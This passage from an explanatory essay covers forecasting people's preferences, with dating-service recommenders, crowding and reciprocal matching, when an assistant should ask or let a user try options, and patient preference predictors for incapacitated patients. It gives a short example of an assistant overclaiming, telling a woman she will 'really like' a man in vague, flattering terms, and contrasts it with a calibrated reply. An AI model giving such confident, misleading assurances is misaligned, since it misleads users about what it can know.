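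chance of ordering two options correctly = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

This follows from plotting each pair of options as a point. The horizontal position is the difference in their predicted scores, and the vertical position is the difference in everything else that affects liking. When both are measured in standard deviations, the points form a round cloud, so every direction from the centre is equally likely. The forecast is wrong only in two opposite wedges, where the other influences outweigh the score. Each wedge has an angle of arccos(r), so the chance of an error is arccos(r)/π, which equals 1/2 − arcsin(r)/π.

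| Correlation | Variance explained | Two options in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1% | 53% |
| 0.20 | 4% | 56% |
| 0.30 | 9% | 60% |
| 0.50 | 25% | 67% |
| 0.70 | 49% | 75% |
| 0.90 | 81% | 86% |

The correlation has to be calculated across the options one person might choose from. To say how well an assistant can choose between two men for Ann, a company needs the correlation across the men she might meet. A correlation across many users would include their rater effects.

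If Ann asks, "Will I like this person?", the assistant also needs to know how often she likes people. Suppose she wants a second date with 40% of the men she meets, and her liking for a man correlates at 0.10 with a score for how well he fits her ideals. The chance that she will want a second date is about 44% for a man who scores higher than 84% of men, and still only about 49% for one who scores higher than 99%.

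An overclaiming assistant might tell a woman about a possible partner, "You'll really like him. You both value honesty and depth, and he has the warmth you've been looking for." This sounds personal but would fit a great many couples, and the assistant can't know how warm he will be with her.

A calibrated reply could be: "I can't tell you much. You've wanted a second date with about 40% of the men you've met, and from what I know about him, I'd put the chance at about 44% this time. He wants children and lives nearby, both of which you asked for. I don't know how the two of you will get on, and you'd learn more from meeting him than from me."

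Ann could never check the 44% herself. Even if she knew that her usual rate was exactly 40%, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference she would need about 1,200 dates with men who had this forecast. The company would have to check its forecasts across many users, by recording each forecast before the date and asking both people about the date afterwards. It should also keep some forecasts hidden from users, because a forecast that Ann has seen may change how she treats X.

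## Choosing for someone whose taste is only partly known

Even a weak score can help noticeably when an assistant can pick the best of a hundred options, and an assistant rarely has to judge just one. The score matters less for a single option. Ann will hardly change her mind about one man because the chance of a second date is 44% instead of 40%.

### What a large pool adds

Suppose an assistant's scores for the men Ann might meet correlate with her liking at r, and both follow bell curves. Measured in standard deviations from the average, her liking for a man is:

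liking = r × his score + a part unrelated to the score

The part of her liking that is unrelated to the score averages zero whichever man the assistant picks. Her expected liking for the man with the highest score is therefore r times the expected highest score, which grows slowly with the number of men.

| Number of men | r = 0.10 | r = 0.20 | r = 0.50 | Perfect prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
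| 10 | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.77 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.25 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 0.32 | 0.65 | 1.62 | 3.24 |

If the correlation is 0.20 and the assistant chooses from 100 men, Ann would prefer its choice to a randomly picked man about 64% of the time. To double the gain it gets from choosing among ten men, the assistant would need either about 600 men or a correlation of 0.40.

The calculation also assumes that the correlation is as strong among the highest scores as among the rest, which may not be true. On a dating site, for example, some of the highest-scoring men may have exaggerated in their profiles.

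### When everyone is sent to the same people

If a dating service can predict only target effects, meaning how much each man appeals to women in general, it ranks the men in the same order for every woman and recommends the same few to all of them. Those men can't date everyone who receives the recommendation, whereas any number of people can watch the same recommended film.

If each man can have only one partner, predicting target effects can't raise women's average liking for their partners, because when one woman is paired with the most popular man, another is paired with the least popular. Predicting pair-specific effects can raise that average. The nine ratings by Ann, Ben and Cat average 5, but pairing Ann with X, Ben with Z and Cat with Y gives an average of 7.

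*Integrating Predictive Models into Two-Sided Recommendations* (Sekiya, Otani and colleagues, 2026) studied crowding on CoupLink, a Japanese dating service. CoupLink predicts how likely a man and a woman are to log in and to like each other, and multiplies these probabilities to get the chance of a match. It then shows each man the women he is most likely to match with. In the region around Tokyo, the busiest 0.1% of women received 4.6% of all recommendations. Their matches led to an exchange of messages about a third as often as other women's matches did.

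The researchers limited how many matches a woman could expect from each day's recommendations to 1.5. Their program goes through all the pairs, starting with the likeliest match, and recommends each one unless the man's list is full or the woman has reached her limit. To judge the results, they assumed that a woman with several matches in a day pursues only one of them, chosen at random. If she expects μ matches, the chance that a particular match counts is:

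(1 − e^(−μ))/μ

This is 95% for a woman who expects 0.1 matches and 32% for one who expects three.

In simulations, the limit reduced total matches by 21% compared with CoupLink's existing system but raised the number of matches that counted by 7%. A woman's chance of getting at least one match rose from 8.6% to 9.3%, while a man's fell from 4.9% to 4.0%. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much a match with a very busy woman is worth.

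CoupLink tried the new system around Tokyo for two weeks in January 2026, using two other regions for comparison. Women received more likes, but matches did not clearly increase, and people sent slightly fewer messages. When Sekiya and colleagues excluded the busiest 0.1% of women, the number of matches that counted rose and messaging did not change. But the system works by moving recommendations away from these women, so excluding them keeps the gains in the results while removing the losses. With so few regions, such small differences could also have other causes.

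Most of the benefit may come from considering both people's reactions, as reciprocal recommenders do. Tomita and Yokoyama (2025), in *Balancing Fairness and High Match Rates in Reciprocal Recommender Systems*, simulated a market with 75 people on one side and 50 on the other, in which nobody was generally more popular than anyone else. Ranking people by the user's own preferences gave about 79 expected matches. Ranking them by the product of the two people's probabilities of liking each other gave 133, and the best method for coordinating everyone's lists gave 136. As popularity became more unequal, most methods produced fewer matches, and more users would have been better off with someone else's place in the recommendations.

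Tomita (2026), in *MODE*, repeatedly updates each user's list to the best one available, based on what everyone else sees, until the lists stop changing or start to repeat. In simulations using data from about 2,000 users of a real dating platform, this produced over 10% more expected matches than other methods that give each user a fixed list. The simulations assume the predicted preferences are correct, so they test how to use predictions, not how accurate the predictions are.

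### Another person's reaction

In 2009 Daniel Gilbert and colleagues tested a simple way to use target effects. Women predicted how much they would enjoy a five-minute speed date, using either the man's profile and photograph or only a report of how much another woman had enjoyed a date with him. Predictions based on the other woman's report were off by about half as much, yet the women thought the profile would lead to more accurate predictions.

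Two women's ratings of the same man have little in common except his target effect. In the speed-dating studies by Joel and colleagues, target effects made up about a quarter of the variance, so the two ratings would correlate at about 0.25. A woman who simply repeated another's rating would have a squared error 1.5 times that of guessing the average for every date. If Gilbert's participants were similar, the other woman's reaction was a poor forecast and the profile was an even worse one. The reaction may have done better partly because it gave the women some idea of how enjoyable speed dates usually are, which the profile didn't.

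More reports would help. The average reaction of ten earlier dates would correlate with Ann's at about 0.44, though no number of reports could raise the correlation above 0.50. The experiment had only 25 participants, but its result fits the speed-dating evidence that shared opinion is easier to predict than particular attraction. Ann can't learn from other women's reports how her taste differs from theirs, and if every woman followed such reports, the same men would again get most of the attention.

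### When to ask and when to try

An assistant can also ask Ann or let her try the options. Suppose it has written two drafts of an answer for her and is 75% sure that she would prefer the detailed one. The wrong draft would waste five minutes of her time, and answering a question would take her half a minute. The value of asking is:

(chance that her answer is right − chance that the assistant is right without it) × cost of a mistake − cost of asking

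If the assistant is 75% confident and Ann knows which draft she would prefer, asking her saves an average of 0.25 × 5 − 0.5 = 0.75 minutes, so the assistant should ask. If it were 95% confident, asking would take more time than it saved. If Ann's answer were right only 85% of the time, the assistant would gain nothing by asking at 75% confidence. If her answer were right less than 75% of the time, there would be no point in asking, because the assistant would do better to ignore the answer.

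Trying things out is most useful when the lesson applies to many later choices. Ann may not know which draft she prefers until she has read both, which takes three minutes. Reading both isn't worthwhile for one answer, because it saves only 1.25 minutes on average. But if she will need 20 similar answers and has the same preference each time, it saves 25 minutes.

A date mostly teaches Ann about one man, but it can still be worthwhile because she may live with her choice for decades. Suppose the assistant picks the best five of 100 men using a score that correlates at 0.20 with her liking. Ann dates each of them once and keeps seeing the one she likes best. If one date were enough to know how much she would like a man, she would gain about 1.5 standard deviations, as much as if she could perfectly predict which of ten men she would like most. Dating five randomly picked men would already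 give her a gain of 1.16. If her reaction on the date correlated at only 0.5 with the part of her later liking that the score does not predict, she would still gain about 1.0, twice as much as from choosing by the score alone.

So an assistant should infer what it can with little effort, ask about filters and about traits on which people disagree, and leave the rest to a trial. Recent experiments give some support for asking. In 2023 Belinda Li and colleagues had language models question people about matters such as what they liked to read. People's answers were often more informative than instructions they wrote or examples they labelled, and they found that answering took less effort. In 2024 Chinmaya Andukuri and colleagues trained a model to ask users questions so that it could give them better answers. A judge preferred its answers to the original model's on 72% of tasks, but another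 language model simulated the users. Real users may not know what they want or may not want to answer.

More questions help only if the assistant can use the replies. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng found that GPT-4's accuracy rose from 53% with five of a patient's earlier answers to 64% with ten, then levelled off. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) tested predictions of people's decisions about who should receive a donated kidney. A small neural network fitted to 20 of a person's own answers was right 82% of the time, or 76% when people could also be undecided. Language models given the same 20 answers hardly improved. The answers therefore contained useful information, though the network may partly have learned principles that nearly everyone shares.

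### How recommendations change preferences

A recommender system's predictions can affect the ratings it learns from. In 2003 Dan Cosley and colleagues had users of the film site MovieLens rate films a second time. For some films, the site displayed a false prediction one star above or below the user's first rating, and the new ratings moved towards it.

Showing people a predicted rating can make the predictor look more accurate than it is, because their own ratings may move towards it. Suppose Ann would rate a film 6 but sees a predicted rating of 8 and moves a fifth of the way towards it. She gives the film 6.4, so the error falls from 2 to 1.6 and the squared error falls by 36%, although the prediction of her taste hasn't improved. The false match scores at OkCupid suggest that predictions can change behaviour as well as ratings.

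Narrow exposure has a similar effect even if nobody sees a prediction. Suppose Ann likes 70% of thrillers and would like 85% of comedies, but her assistant has classified her as a thriller fan. It recommends only thrillers and is right 70% of the time. Her record fills up with thrillers she enjoyed, which seems to confirm the classification. She may also come to like thrillers more because she watches so many. Similarly, a dating service could correctly predict that she will end up with an engineer if it introduces her only to engineers.

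The assistant can find its mistake only by sometimes recommending something else. In 1933, William Thompson proposed choosing each option with a probability equal to its chance of being the best. If the evidence gives thrillers an 80% chance of being the better choice for Ann, the assistant recommends a comedy one time in five. If she dislikes the comedies, it recommends fewer of them. This works well for films, where a poor choice wastes an evening. A poor recommendation of a partner also wastes another person's time and raises their hopes.

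### Patients who cannot speak

When a patient is unconscious and has left no instructions, doctors often ask a relative to decide. The relative should choose what the patient would have chosen, a standard ethicists call substituted judgment.

In 2006 Shalowitz and colleagues reviewed 16 studies of how well relatives and other surrogates predict which treatments a patient would want. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* explains that patients said whether they would want treatments such as resuscitation in imagined situations, and their surrogates independently predicted the answers. Across 2,595 pairs and 19,526 answers, surrogates were right 68% of the time. According to *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate*, surrogates chosen by the patients did no better than legally assigned relatives, and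 earlier conversations about the patient's wishes did not significantly help.

Even 68% may overstate how much surrogates know about the individual. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* describes a study in which 200 pairs of patients and surrogates considered four decisions about treating a stroke. Readers can use the published figures to compare the surrogates with the average-answer baseline, which here means always predicting what most patients chose.

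| Clot-dissolving drug compared with | Surrogates right | Majority's choice right |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 96% | 97.5% |
| A procedure to remove the clot | 87% | 90.5% |
| Joining a standard trial | 74% | 78.5% |
| Joining an adaptive trial | 49% | 58% |

The baseline was more accurate than the surrogates on all four decisions. Surrogates were very accurate about the drug because nearly everyone wanted it, but they were only about as accurate as chance when patients were most divided.

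In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed using population data to predict what a patient would want. As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* explains, they wanted to survey many people about imagined medical situations and base the predictions on facts such as age, education and religion. Critics objected that even an accurate prediction would not respect a patient's autonomy if it relied on other people's wishes.

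### The proposal for a personalised predictor

Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) responded by proposing P4 in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*. P4 would be a language model further trained on a patient's own emails, medical records, questionnaire answers or past choices. It would predict which treatment the patient would want, how much say they would want their family to have, and how sure the patient would be.

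Earp and colleagues describe a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state whose husband and parents disagree about what she would have wanted. A survey might suggest that most women like her would refuse continued tube feeding, while her own writing might suggest that she would accept it. Earp and colleagues argue that P4, a personalised predictor, would only need to be somewhat more accurate than surrogates, who do little better than chance. The stroke study suggests that it should also be more accurate than a predictor that uses only population data, because otherwise there is little reason to collect a patient's private emails.

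The closest test so far is *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), which used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland. It compared three models: one built from demographic facts, one from information likely to be in medical records, and one that added richer information about the person's preferences. All three predicted whether someone would want resuscitation more accurately than the person's partner did, and the best was right 70.6% of the time. That accuracy is less impressive if most people gave the same answer. If 65% of them wanted resuscitation, for example, predicting "yes" for everyone would have been nearly as accurate. None of the models learned from a person's own writing, so the study doesn't test that part of the proposal.

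In April 2026, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues were still working on a full prototype of their preference predictor. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* cites the digital twins that reproduced people's survey answers 85% as accurately as people reproduced their own as evidence that it could work. But later versions of those twins predicted real-money choices poorly, so success on survey questions is weak evidence about life-or-death decisions.

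### Arguments for and against

Some critics say that respecting a patient means understanding the reasons behind their wishes, and that a language model can't do this. Earp and colleagues reply that knowing whether a patient would want treatment helps even if nobody knows why they would. A model could also point to evidence, such as an old email in which the patient wrote that he would never want to live in the condition of a friend's father. His family could then judge how much the email matters.

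*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (Marchegiani, 2026) argues that a model that predicts a patient's preferences adds little. If the patient wrote an email that shows what they would want, the family can read it themselves, in its full context. If no relevant evidence exists, the model can at best predict what similar people want, in an answer that sounds as if it came from someone who knew the patient.

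Hundreds of weak clues about a person can together support a prediction that no single clue could. The ridge regression on the digital-twin records worked this way, but it had to learn what the clues predicted from other people's answers. Such a predictor would combine personal facts with population patterns, so it would only partly answer the objection about autonomy.

Nobody can check a prediction with a patient who never wakes up, and the illness may have changed the minds of those who recover. Earp and colleagues suggest testing predictions against healthy people's answers about imagined situations and, where possible, on people who are about to lose the ability to decide. This is probably the best available test, but *Patient preference predictors revisited* objects that predictors ignore the setting, the timing and the patient's relationships. Someone's answer to a survey about resuscitation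 may not show what they would want after two weeks in intensive care.

Patients' wishes also change. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* estimates that about 30% of patients change their end-of-life preferences unpredictably. If 30% of answers to a yes-or-no question changed on a retest, the limit on accuracy would be between 70% and 82%, by the formula for choices given earlier. Surrogates and existing models might then be closer to the limit than their scores suggest.

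A predictor could also repeat past unfairness. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) notes that Black and Hispanic patients in the United States are less likely than white patients to have do-not-resuscitate orders, partly because of historical mistrust. A model trained on such records could treat distrust of hospitals as a wish for every treatment. Privacy is another concern, although patients could consent in advance and hospitals could run the model on their own computers.

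Even without greater accuracy, a predictor could help patients who have no relatives and relieve families who feel that a death is their responsibility alone. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 people who had made decisions for patients supported the idea, but they wanted surrogates to decide how to use the predictions. The other five said they would not use one because they had based their decisions on what was best for the patient, not on what the patient would have chosen.

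How sure a predictor must be depends on how bad each mistake would be. If wrongly withholding treatment is k times as bad as wrongly giving it, doctors should withhold it only when the chance that the patient would refuse is above k/(k + 1). For k = 4, this is 80%. A model that is right 70% of the time overall may still give predictions above 80% for some patients, but doctors can rely on them only if the model's probabilities are accurate. When possible, doctors can start a treatment for a limited time and stop it if it isn't helping, which leaves time to learn more.

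A preference predictor may be most promising when used before a patient loses the ability to decide. Earp and colleagues describe a suggestion by Angela Ballantyne and Rochelle Style that a predictor could draft someone's advance instructions for that person to correct. This lets the patient check the predictions while still able to do so. The patient should probably review the draft more than once, because preferences can change. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025), people discussed their future care with an AI agent over five rounds. Their tolerance for pain was mostly stable, but their concern about cost changed more, especially after they considered situations involving money or dependence on others.
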